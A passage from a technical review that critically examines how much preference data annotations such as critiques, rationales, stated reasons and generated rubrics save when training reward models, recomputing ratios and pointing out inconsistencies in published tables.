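| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.0 | more than 200,000 | more than 40 | more than 19.5 |

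The paper doesn't explain the figure of forty, but it presumably comes from dividing 200,000 by 5,000. If so, forty is a lower bound. The plain curve had not reached the GPT-4 Turbo line at 200,000 pairs, so the true ratio could be 45 or 400, or the curve might never reach the line, in which case there is no ratio. If the largest plain set had been 100,000 pairs, the same experiment would have produced a claim of at least twenty.

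The 5,000 pairs had a total of 10,000 critiques, which replaced at least 195,000 additional plain pairs, or about 20 per critique. The conclusion's wording is therefore better, provided "as valuable as 40" is changed to "more than 40".

GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the 5,970 test responses. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs and given these critiques during testing outperformed one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. The researchers never tested an enriched model without the test critiques, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain.

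The figures of 62,000 and 90,000 pairs are also estimates, read off the line between the results at 50,000 and 100,000. No reward model was trained on either number of pairs. They imply an odd shape for the plain curve, which would rise from 56.5% at 5,000 pairs to 59.2% at 62,000, or 0.7 points per doubling, and then gain another 2.2 points by 90,000, or about 4 points per doubling.

The large ratios depend on the flat stretch of the plain curve. If that curve had risen by 4 points per doubling from the start, the 4.9 points added by Command R+ critiques would have given a ratio of 2.3 instead of 18, and the 11.5 points from GPT-4 Turbo critiques would have given a ratio of about 7.

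Sampling error in the test set also makes these readings uncertain. Each RewardBench average has a standard error of nearly one point. If the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.7 points either way. The ratio for Command R+ on the implied curve could then be from about 8 to 28. This range leaves out variation between training runs, since the researchers report a single accuracy for each configuration and no spread.

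The training settings could also have affected the plain curve. Ye and colleagues describe a batch size of 32 and one pass of 155 steps for all their reward models, which fits only the set of 5,000 pairs. One pass over 200,000 pairs takes 6,250 steps. They describe no separate tuning for the larger sets. If they used the small set's learning rate for the larger ones, the plain curve may be too low at the larger sizes, which would make every ratio too high. For the LLaMA 2 checkpoint, they mention tuning the learning rate only for runs with critiques, but the forty-pair figure doesn't depend on that checkpoint.

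### Rising and falling sections inside the average

The plain model that started from Command-35B scored 24.9% on Chat after training on 5,000 pairs. With 358 test pairs, that is more than nine standard errors below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the score to 38.3%, still well below chance. This increase accounted for almost 30% of the critiques' gain on the overall average.

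Chat should be the easy section, because Lambert and colleagues built it mostly from pairs in which a strong language model's answer competes with a much weaker one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B. In Chat Hard, many of the wrong answers are superficially attractive. Starling-RM, a 34-billion-parameter reward model they tested, scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard. The plain model in the critique experiment showed the opposite pattern, scoring 24.9% on Chat and 69.3% on Chat Hard. A reward model that had learned to prefer shorter or plainer answers would score this way, but Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation.

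More training data reversed the pattern. Ye and colleagues report that Chat accuracy reached 91% at 10,000 pairs, apparently with or without critiques. Chat Hard accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew, and it fell further without critiques. A shift from favoring plain answers to favoring polished ones would explain both changes.

The equivalence ratio therefore differs greatly between sections, and forty is wrong for both. On Chat, 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave 38.3%, while 10,000 plain pairs apparently gave about 91%, so the ratio is below 2. On Chat Hard, the critiques gave 79.6%, while the curve for plain pairs starts at 69.3% and falls, so no number of plain pairs in the tested range would match the critiques.

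The opposing trends would also explain why the average was flat for so long. Suppose the plain model kept its 91% on Chat and the four sections were weighted equally. For its average to match the 61.4% from Command R+ critiques at about 90,000 pairs, its mean accuracy on the other three sections must have fallen from 67.0% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. That seems unlikely. The researchers may instead have weighted the sections by their number of prompts, which makes Chat count for much less. Accuracy on the other sections would then have fallen only from 68.0% to 66.0%. If Chat accuracy held up, accuracy outside Chat fell under either weighting while the number of plain pairs grew eighteenfold.

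The average is also low for a reward model of this size. In the original RewardBench results, one seven-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.8% across the four sections (96.9%, 58.1%, 87.1% and 77.0%). None of the 21 reward models trained on the 5,000 pairs exceeded 70.4%. The ratios were measured at accuracy levels that developers had already well surpassed in 2024, and an annotation that helps at those levels may not help a more accurate reward model.

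### Gains in the text that don't match the table

Ye and colleagues report four gains in average RewardBench score. Averaging their section scores doesn't reproduce most of these gains, whether the sections are weighted equally or by number of prompts.

| Critiques and checkpoint | Stated gain (points) | Sections weighted equally | Sections weighted by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 | 16 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
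| GPT-4 Turbo, Command-35B | 14 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Command R+, LLaMA 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Command R+, Command-35B | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Only the last figure roughly fits, and only with prompt weighting. On Command-35B, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy by 13.4 points on Chat, 10.3 on Chat Hard, 8.8 on Safety and 13.5 on Reasoning. No weighting of these gains can produce the stated 14 points, because an average can't exceed its largest component. PandaLM accuracy rose by 13.9 points on that checkpoint, so the researchers may have taken the number from the wrong column. But that column gives 17.1 for LLaMA 2, not the stated 16. The stated gains and section scores are the same in the first and published versions, so the discrepancy remained after peer review.

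These errors don't directly change the figure of forty, which depends on the plotted curves, not the stated gains. But if the plotted averages contain similar errors, the other ratios could be quite wrong. At 4 points per doubling, the 2.5-point difference between the stated 14 and the calculated 11.5 corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in the number of pairs.

The training set sizes are also inconsistent. The set-up includes no sets of 10,000 or 20,000 pairs, but the analysis refers to both. The charts for individual sections have a mark at 10,000, so the researchers probably trained additional models at that size and left them off the chart of the average. If so, the omission matters because Chat accuracy changes sharply between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs.

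The 20,000 figure is more puzzling. Ye and colleagues write that the plain and enriched curves on Reasoning converge only at that size. But they also report in an appendix that the model with Command R+ critiques consistently outperforms the plain one on Reasoning, and they place the convergence of the overall averages near 200,000. These statements would be consistent if 20,000 were a misprint for 200,000. Someone with 50,000 pairs could expect no benefit from critiques on Reasoning if 20,000 is right, but a continuing benefit if it is a misprint.

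### Checkpoints and annotating models where critiques did not help

The scaling experiment used only one of the three checkpoints, and the other two gave very different results at 5,000 pairs. The RewardBench columns are again unweighted means of the section scores.

| Critiques | RewardBench, LLaMA 2 (%) | RewardBench, Command-35B | RewardBench, Command R | PandaLM, Command-35B | PandaLM, Command R |
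|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 | 36.8 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 | 43.8 | 54.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 45.0 | 54.7 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 50.7 | 51.3 |

On Command R, the checkpoint that had already learned from preference data, critiques from five of the six annotating models lowered the RewardBench average by 4 to 8 points. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised it by 0.9 points, but lowered it by 0.6 if the sections are weighted by number of prompts. On PandaLM, critiques from all six models lowered the reward model's score by 9 to 12 points. Ye and colleagues describe this as "limited improvement when starting from a strong preference tuned model", but most of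 the critiques made the reward model substantially worse.

The PandaLM results for Command-35B also give the claim little support. The model scored 36.8% without critiques and 50.7% with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, about what guessing would achieve. On Command R, the same critiques lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 51.3%. They seem to have replaced whatever the reward model had learned about such pairs, good or bad, with nearly random choices. Ye and colleagues published no scaling curve for PandaLM, so there is no equivalence ratio for this test.

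The plain Command R model also beat the model behind the forty-pairs claim, averaging 69.5% on RewardBench against 68.0%. If a checkpoint with preference training is available, a developer may therefore gain more from starting with it than from buying GPT-4 Turbo's critiques for a base model. The earlier preference data cost money, but the developer doesn't have to pay for them again.

Poor critiques can do harm even on a weak checkpoint. On LLaMA 2, critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered accuracy by 15 points on Chat Hard, 21 on Safety and 11 on Reasoning. Chat accuracy rose from 20.1% to 56.7%, which offset most of the loss in the average. The harm from low-quality critiques appears in the abstract of the paper's first version, but only in the text of later versions.

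The researchers scored critiques from five of the annotating models for accuracy and completeness, using GPT-4's critiques as the reference. LLaMA2-7B-Chat had the lowest combined score, 0.55, and the other four were between 0.62 and 0.64. Within that narrow range, the score did not predict how much the critiques would help. Mixtral had the highest combined score but added only 1.1 points on Command-35B, while Command R+ scored almost the same and added 4.9. GPT-4 Turbo has no score, so the "high-quality" critiques in the claim are just those from the annotating model that helped most.

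The benefit also shrank as the training set grew. At 5,000 pairs, critiques from Command R+ gave a ratio of about 18. At 200,000 pairs, the plain model and the model enriched with 400,000 critiques had about the same overall average, so the ratio was close to 1. This agrees with the result on Command R, since in both cases the model had already learned from a lot of preference data.

Ye and colleagues suggest that better critiques would remain useful with larger datasets, noting that GPT-4 Turbo's line is still clearly above the plain curve at 200,000 pairs. But that line shows a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs. They did not train one on 50,000 or 200,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, so the size of the advantage from those critiques there is unknown. It might persist, because GPT-4 Turbo can recognise errors that a reward model doesn't learn to find from 200,000 human labels, or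 it might shrink as the advantage from Command R+ did.

### Is it only distillation?

The researchers address the objection that critiques merely pass on the annotating model's judgment, a form of knowledge distillation. To test this, they asked Command R+ to rate each test response from 0 to 10 and counted a pair as correct if the preferred response got the higher rating. They treat the result as a possible upper bound on what a reward model could learn by distillation. Command R+ got 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs right, whereas the reward model with its critiques got 81.4%. They conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge.

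Command R+'s accuracy of 6.7% is suspiciously low for a two-way choice. If it were really wrong about 93% of the pairs, one could reverse its verdicts and have an excellent judge. The score is so low because the scoring rule requires a strictly higher rating for the preferred response, so ties count as errors. This rule comes from RewardBench and causes no problems for reward models that output scores with many decimal places. With only eleven possible ratings, ties are common, especially on Reasoning, where a correct program and one with a small bug look much alike. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that many of the errors on Reasoning were ties, but they don't say how many and don't adjust the score.

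Giving half credit for ties, as if the judge tossed a coin, could raise the strict accuracy of 6.7% to at most 53%. When Command R+ wrote a critique before rating, it broke some of the ties and its strict accuracy rose to 36.9%, which half credit could raise to at most 68%. However, half credit is a poor substitute for knowing which response the judge would have picked if it had to choose.

The first version of the paper contains a better estimate. It includes Command R+'s RewardBench leaderboard score as a judge that sees both responses and picks one. Ye and colleagues explained in a footnote that the leaderboard score was higher because comparing two responses is arguably easier than rating them one at a time. The later version omits the score and the footnote.

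| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ rates each response | 54.6 | 27.7 | 67.1 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ writes a critique, then rates | 56.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 36.9 |
| Command R+ compares both responses | 95.1 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 70.4 |
| Plain reward model (Command-35B, 5,000 pairs) | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| Reward model with Command R+ critiques | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 |

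With the third row as the baseline, the enriched model's lead on Reasoning shrinks from 75 points to 11. That lead still needs explaining, and it counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the reward model just copies its critic. But the reward model also had the human labels, so it could combine them with the critic's judgments.

A rough calculation shows how much pooling the two models' judgments could achieve. It assumes that the plain reward model and Command R+ each estimate the true difference in quality with independent, normally distributed noise, just large enough to give their separate accuracies of 71.8% and 70.4%. Combining their estimates optimally would then give about 78% accuracy, which would account for 6.6 of the 9.6 points that the critiques added to the plain model's accuracy. The assumption of independent errors makes this estimate generous, but the restriction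 to a one-step comparison pulls it the other way, since Command R+ could probably judge better after writing a critique.

The results on the Command R checkpoint suggest more direct copying. The plain reward model scored 90.3% on Reasoning, but with critiques from Command R+ it fell to 72.8%, close to the 70.4% that Command R+ scored as a judge. A reward model that used the critiques only as extra evidence should not have lost so much. It seems to have learned to rely on the critiques even where it would have been more accurate without them. The 155 training steps may have been too few for it to learn when to ignore a critique.

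The missing control is more serious for the forty-pairs claim, because the critiques behind it came from GPT-4 Turbo, while the judge baseline used only Command R+. Ye and colleagues don't report how accurately GPT-4 Turbo judges these pairs, either by rating responses or by comparing them. They also didn't train a plain reward model on either annotating model's choices. If GPT-4 Turbo can pick the better response more than 68% of the time on average, its critiques could produce the whole result just by revealing which response it prefers. GPT-4 Turbo may also favour its own writing, which would raise accuracy on the 100 Chat pairs that compare an answer from a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a weaker answer. But Chat accuracy with its critiques was only 38.3%, so any such bias helped little.

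The researchers also argue that critiques help the judge even at test time, when no training takes place. They infer that a critique adds a step of reasoning as well as transferring knowledge. This is probably true, and the rise from 6.7% to 36.9% fits it, though part of that rise comes from breaking ties. But a benefit from reasoning at test time doesn't show that critiques save training data.

### Replications and later work

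No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison at these sizes. Repeating it exactly would be difficult because Ye and colleagues link to the two test sets but not to their training pairs or the Command-35B checkpoint. Any group with a public preference dataset of 200,000 pairs and a recent base model could repeat it approximately. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete as an annotating model, so a repetition could use much stronger critiques, and it would also start from a stronger base model. The experiments so far suggest that better critiques would raise the number of pairs each critique is worth, while a stronger base model would lower it.

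A repetition would also need a harder test. By October 2024, the best reward models scored above 85% on every section of RewardBench, which leaves little room to measure a gap. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, is harder, but its final score is also an unweighted average, over six domains, so one domain that moves in the wrong direction could again distort a ratio. The repetition should therefore report the ratio for each domain.

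Later work has not settled whether the result extends to critiques written by people. Ye and colleagues mention in an appendix that they trained on a small number of human critiques early in the project and got slightly higher accuracy than with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. They give no numbers and don't explain who critiqued the test responses. This experiment is the least documented in the paper, though it is the most relevant to anyone who plans to pay annotators for critiques.

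*EnGRICH* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B as reward models that write out their judgments, and varies the share of the training data that comes with a human critique. At each level of coverage, it measures benchmark performance and the quality of the models' critiques. This design can help someone decide how many of their existing pairs to annotate. It doesn't measure how many additional pairs without critiques would have had the same effect as the critiques, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of forty.

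## What other annotations have saved

Only two of the studies on other annotations plot performance against the amount of preference data both with and without the annotation. One adds written rationales to pairs of chatbot answers, and the other adds stated reasons to simulated robot tasks. Studies of self-written critiques, rubrics and strength ratings report gains in accuracy, but not how many pairs without the annotation would have produced the same gains.

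### Rationales as an extra training target

Just and colleagues add rationales to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Although DPO trains no separate reward model, it gives each answer y an implicit reward,

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does, and β is a constant. An answer's reward therefore rises as training makes it more likely. The new loss adds a term for predicting the rationale:

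loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) − γ log π(rationale).

The policy predicts the rationale from the prompt, both answers and the label, and γ sets the weight of this task. The experiments measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers, not how accurately the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs, so any data-saving ratio from them applies only to the policy.

In the main experiments, the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct was both the policy and the annotating model. The researchers fine-tuned it on the preferred answers to get the starting model, then trained it on 1,000 to 12,000 pairs with and without rationales. GPT-4o compared the trained and starting models' answers to 512 test prompts. On Orca, a public preference dataset, DPO without rationales levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the policy reached 60% with 3,000 pairs, an equivalence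 ratio of 3.

That figure is approximate, because the win rates have an error of up to three points and the plain curve is nearly flat around 9,000 pairs. A small error could therefore move the crossing point by thousands of pairs. The policy trained with rationales eventually won more than 66% of comparisons, which plain DPO never did. But no plain set had more than 12,000 pairs, so the lower bound on the ratio at that level may be barely above 1. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, plain DPO got worse with more pairs, so a ratio there would partly measure how much DPO overfits.

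In a direct comparison, the policy trained with rationales on only 1,000 pairs won more often than it lost against a DPO model trained on 11,000. That would put the ratio of pairs needed without rationales to pairs needed with them above 11. But the policy needed 3,000 pairs to match DPO's win rate against the starting model. The two comparisons would agree if the judge ranked all the models on a single scale, so some feature of the answers must count for more in one comparison than in the other. Length is an obvious candidate.

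On Orca, answers averaged 364 characters after training with rationales and 2,021 after training without them. The judge had to choose the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" answer, and many rationales included praise for brevity too. One, for a question about hormones, describes the rejected answer as going "into excessive detail". The policy could therefore have raised its win rate just by learning to be brief. Plain DPO was also an oddly weak baseline. The preferred answers in its training data averaged 784 characters and the rejected ones 978, so a model that had learned from them shouldn't have written answers of about 2,000 characters.

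Length doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rationales raised the length-corrected win rate above plain DPO's for both Mistral and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Mistral's answers had almost the same average length with rationales (1,750) as without (1,759). This is better evidence for rationales than the Orca win rates, but it covers only one size of training set, so it doesn't show how much preference data they save.

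Just and colleagues also shuffled the rationales across pairs. The resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons with the policy trained on the original rationales. When they reversed the meaning of the rationales, the policy won 10%. The content of the extra text clearly matters. But they didn't compare the shuffled version with plain DPO. The original version beat plain DPO in only about 60% of comparisons, so a policy that won less than 1% against the original was almost certainly far worse than plain DPO. The gap between the original and shuffled versions therefore mostly reflects the damage from learning to write irrelevant text.

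The annotating model's preferences are less of a concern here than in the critique experiment, because the policy wrote its own rationales. Rationales from other models with three to eight billion parameters worked about as well. The benefit depended on the starting model. For values of γ from 1 to 10, the policy with rationales won 60–66% of comparisons with plain DPO when both started from the Mistral base model, and 55–62% when they started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. When they started from Zephyr, a version of Mistral already trained on preference data, the policy won 55–58% with general rationales but tied with detailed ones (48–51%). As with critiques, the annotation seems to help less when the model has already learned from preference data.

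### The information bound

The same paper offers a theoretical reason to expect a saving. Let S be the prompt and the two answers, Z the label, R the rationale and θ the trained parameters. The mutual information I(θ; Z) measures how much the parameters reveal about the labels. The entropy H(R | Z) measures how unpredictable the rationale is to someone who knows the label. Just and colleagues bound the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data by

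√(2c² (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)) / n) for plain pairs, and

√(2c² (I(θ; Z) + η + δ) / n) with rationales.

Here c depends on how widely the loss varies, and η is an upper limit on H(R | Z). δ is an upper limit on I(θ; S | Z, R), the information that the parameters retain about the answers beyond the label and rationale. If the sum in brackets is three times as large for plain pairs, the same bound requires three times as many of them.

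The two conditions for a saving conflict. η is small only if the label nearly determines the rationale, in which case the rationale adds almost nothing to the label. When η is zero, I(θ; S | Z, R) equals I(θ; S | Z), and the second bound has the same form as the first. Any saving then depends on the assumption that a model trained with rationales memorises much less about its training answers, an assumption the researchers only partly justify. The theorem also describes a model that reads the rationale before predicting the preference, whereas their loss trains the model to write the rationale.

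A second theorem gives a formula for how much information a rationale adds about the label once the answers are known. A rationale that supports the labelled winner nine times out of ten adds 0.53 bits if the answers alone leave the label at 50–50, but only 0.21 bits if they already make one label 90% likely. Rationales are therefore most informative on close calls. But every plain training pair already contains the label, so the formula is a better guide to how much a rationale would reveal about the label at test time than to how much a model learns from it in training.

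The theory does fit one result. General rationales, which cite qualities such as clarity and conciseness, raised the win rate with fewer preference pairs than detailed rationales did. The researchers suggest that general rationales contain less irrelevant information and transfer more easily between prompts. General rationales may also have been better at training the policy to write shorter responses.

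### Reasons that constrain the reward

Hwang and colleagues split each robot trajectory's representation into a part that lies along the stated reason and a remainder. Let φ be the vector for the trajectory, and let θ and ψ be a fixed language encoder's vectors for the task description and the reason. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. Projecting φ onto the reason gives

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, with the remainder φ⊥ = φ − φ∥,

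so the reward splits into φ∥·θ, which has to explain the preference, and φ⊥·θ. The penalty in the stricter of their two versions is the squared difference between the two trajectories' values of φ⊥·θ.

In the toy box example, suppose that the first coordinate encodes size and the second colour, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). A plain reward model might represent the large red box as (0.5, 2) and the small blue one as (−0.5, −2), which gives rewards of 1.6 and −1.6. The difference of 3.2 produces a loss of only 0.04, so further training changes the model little, although 2.4 of the 3.2 comes from colour. With the colours swapped, the large box gets −0.8 and the small one 0.8, so the wrong box gets the higher reward. If the loss includes the reason for the preference, which is size, only the 0.8 from size counts towards the preference. This gives a loss of 0.37, and colour adds a penalty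 of 2.4² = 5.76. Training then shifts the representation from colour towards size.

The main experiment used ManiSkill, a robot simulator. A robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the Pick task and always blue in the Place task. Reward models learned both tasks from computer-generated pairs. With 1,000 pairs per task and unchanged colours, every method scored at least 94%, so adding reasons could save almost no data. With swapped colours, plain models scored 54% on Pick after training on that task alone and 60% after training on both. The stricter version with reasons scored 82%.

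An appendix repeats the two-task experiment with different numbers of pairs. All the accuracies below are for swapped colours.

| Accuracy (%), by pairs per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, plain | 57.3 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Pick, reasons as an extra loss | 54.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
| Pick, reasons as a strict constraint | 73.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 91.3 |
| Place, plain | 66.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
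| Place, reasons as an extra loss | 73.3 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Place, reasons as a strict constraint | 74.7 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 |

On Pick, 200 pairs per task with the strict constraint gave accuracy four points higher than 2,000 plain ones, so the ratio is more than 10. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/150, which would fit three training runs tested on 50 pairs each. In that case, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is larger than the four-point difference, and averaging over runs doesn't reduce it if they share the same test pairs. The result for 500 pairs is more reliable because its accuracy was almost 13 points above the largest plain set's. It gives a ratio of more than 4. On Place, the first 200 pairs with reasons match about 440 plain ones, for a ratio of 2.2.

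Hwang and colleagues conclude that the plain models "quickly hit a performance ceiling". If so, no number of plain pairs could match the benefit of adding reasons. A ceiling is plausible for a model trained on Pick alone, since nothing in its pairs separates size from colour. The evidence for the two-task model is mixed: between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, its accuracy rose by nine points on Pick but fell by five on Place.

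More plain pairs can help the two-task model because the larger cube is red in one task and blue in the other, so size is the only rule that works for both. Adding 1,000 plain pairs from each of two further tasks raised accuracy on Pick from 60.0% to 70.7%. Doubling the pairs from the original tasks, for the same total of 4,000, raised it to 69.3%. More varied plain pairs may therefore partly substitute for a stated reason.

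The reasons helped much more when the reward model judged from camera images. With swapped colours and 500 pairs per task, plain models trained on a single task scored 16.7% on Pick and 5.3% on Pull, so they had learned to judge by colour and usually chose wrongly when the colours were swapped. Training a plain model on all four tasks together raised these scores to 53.3% and 58.7%, and adding the strict constraint raised them to 96.0% and 98.0%. There is no scaling curve for images, so these results don't show how much preference data the reasons save.

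### One sentence repeated a thousand times

The number of annotations in the cube experiment is hard to define because every pair in the main experiment had the same reason, that the cube is larger. When the researchers kept the reason on a quarter of the 1,000 pairs, accuracy on Pick with swapped colours was 78.3%, compared with 76.7% when they kept it on half and 82.0% when they kept it on all of them. On Place, all three figures were between 94.0% and 94.7%. Arguably, the whole dataset had a single annotation, in which case dividing the number of plain pairs saved by the number of reasons attached would not show how many pairs another reason would save.

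Even that one sentence added no new information, because the plain model also received the task description, which asks the robot to handle the larger cube. The saving came from how the loss used the sentence. Without the constraint on the remainder, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the plain model's 71.0%. Shuffling the reasons would have changed nothing, because they were all identical. A better control would be a plausible but wrong reason, such as "the cube is red", to show how much harm a careless annotator could do.

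The rows labelled "reasons as an extra loss" show results for an adapted version of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). As Hwang and colleagues describe the original method, people say which features of an example matter for the task and then compare the two examples on each of those features. This requires a list of hand-designed features, which the robot tasks didn't have, so the adapted version trains the model to give the preferred trajectory a higher score along the direction of the reason. The ratios in the table scatter around 1, with no consistent saving. In the four-task experiment with images, however, the extra loss raised accuracy on Pick from 53.3% to 80.7%. These results are weak evidence about the original method, which gets more information from each annotator by collecting a separate label for each feature.

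A test with more varied reasons used Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The background colour matched the label in training and the opposite label in testing. With four or five possible reasons per task, the less strict version scored 79.3% on one task and 90.0% on the other, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for the plain model. Without a misleading colour, the reasons did not reliably help on tasks used in training. In another Meta-World experiment, the stricter version scored 84.3% on one training task, five points below the plain model. On a task not used in training, it scored 66.3%, compared with 54.7% for the plain model.

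A program generated all of these reasons from the simulator's true reward function, and was more likely to name components that had contributed more to the preference. Real annotators would make mistakes and mention things that the reward function doesn't include.

### Critiques that the reward model writes itself

The reward models behind the forty-pairs claim need another language model to critique every answer, even after training. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* by training the reward model to write its own critique before it scores an answer. The model first learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the Llama critiques. Finally, it learns to score answers using these critiques, with a loss equal to the usual preference loss plus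 λ times the loss for predicting the critique.

On RewardBench, these models beat plain reward models by 4.65 points at eight billion parameters and by 5.84 at seventy billion. When the reward models chose the best of 16 answers, the critiques raised the win rate of the chosen answers by 1.84 and 0.89 points. The main experiments have no scaling curve for plain reward models, so the slope needed to calculate a ratio has to come from elsewhere, and the result depends heavily on which slope is used. The RewardBench gains would correspond to ratios of 19 and 40 at 1.1 points per doubling of the data, but 2.2 and 2.8 at 4 points per doubling.

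Llama-3.1-405B made the annotations and also chose the preferred answer in every training pair, so the plain models learned from its preferences too and serve as a control for relabelling. Access to its choices therefore can't by itself explain the gain, and that explanation is much weaker here than for the forty-pairs claim.

However, reasoning at test time could explain much of it, because only the enriched models write anything before they score. There is no arm in which both kinds of model reason equally, and in *CAMEL* reflection alone added about half as many points on RewardBench as critiques added to the smaller model here. The tuning was also slightly unequal, because Ankner and colleagues tried several learning rates and numbers of passes for both kinds of model, but also several values of λ for the models with critiques.

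Replacing the original critiques was essential. When the last stage used Llama-3.1-405B's critiques instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. The smaller model then did about a point worse than its plain counterpart, probably because it had learned to score answers from expert critiques but had only its own at test time. The same annotations could therefore have produced a ratio well above 1 or below it, depending on this one training step.

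Writing up to 16 critiques per answer and averaging the scores improved accuracy only on reasoning problems, by at most 0.70 points. The gain came mainly from problems with very short solutions.

Many later reward models also generate text before giving a judgment. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for several of them. The table compares three of them with two conventional reward models that only output a number.

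| Model | Writes first? | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench, hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 92.5 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | No | 95.1 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Yes | 86.0 | 57.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Yes | 91.4 | 70.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Yes | 91.0 | 76.1 |

The models that write have no advantage on RewardBench but a large one on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The later Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on curated plain pairs, did better on the hard pairs than any model in the table, so plain pairs can also teach a model not to be swayed by style. The models in the table also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison gives no ratio.

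### Rubrics from a trained generator

Liu, Yan and colleagues train one model to write a short rubric for each pair of answers, and a second model applies it. To create the training data, a teacher model with 235 billion parameters assesses each answer on relevant dimensions, such as logical consistency, and quotes supporting passages. It then condenses the differences between the preferred and rejected answers into a few criteria. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the preferred answer. A generator with eight billion parameters learns from 3,000 pairs to write similar rubrics, and an off-the-shelf model of the same size acts as the judge.

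They compared this method with a judge that had no rubric and with a generator trained on rubrics that the teacher wrote in one step. RMB, the third benchmark, tests helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubrics written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubrics written after comparing the answers in detail | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

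Average accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 86.0% as the generator's training set grew from 1,000 to 12,000 pairs, a gain of about 0.1 points per doubling. The paper presents this as exceptional data efficiency, and 1,000 pairs is very few, but calculating an equivalence ratio would also require a curve for plain preference data. The results also don't show how many rubrics were necessary. Almost all of the gain over the judge without rubrics came before the first measured point, so a hundred pairs might have been enough.

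The ablation doesn't supply the missing plain curve either. The paper says the variants had identical training configurations, but elsewhere it describes the judge without rubrics as Qwen3-8B, the off-the-shelf model. If that judge was trained on the labels of the 3,000 pairs, its 76.4% is one point on a plain curve. If it wasn't, the table compares training on 3,000 enriched pairs with no training.

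These rubrics also differ from rubrics written for the prompt alone, because the generator reads both answers first and can tailor the criteria to a flaw in one of them. In one published example, the user asks for a function with an unusual name ending in "k", and one answer leaves out the "k". The generated rubric requires the exact name, which leaves the judge almost nothing to decide. A rubric like this is closer to a rationale, and the accuracy in the table largely reflects how well the generator can judge the pair.

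The generator learned this skill from a teacher almost thirty times its size. The paper doesn't report the teacher's accuracy as a judge, or the accuracy of a small model trained on its verdicts alone. The filter on the training rubrics also removes pairs on which the rubric-guided judge disagrees with the label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, so the enriched data may have been cleaner than the same number of plain pairs.

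The number of criteria in a rubric would be a poor measure of how much annotation it contains. In the earlier rubric dataset that Liu, Yan and colleagues examined, most pairs had at least seven criteria. Randomly deleting a few criteria before training changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%.

Training the judge as well raised the average by another 1.2 points, to 87.0%. The judge improved with up to 3,000 examples and then levelled off, even with 20,000. With models of 14 billion parameters, the average reached 88.3%. The paper claims relative improvements over RM-R1 of 5.7% on average and 18% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, which are 4.8 and 13.0 percentage points.

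### Strength ratings

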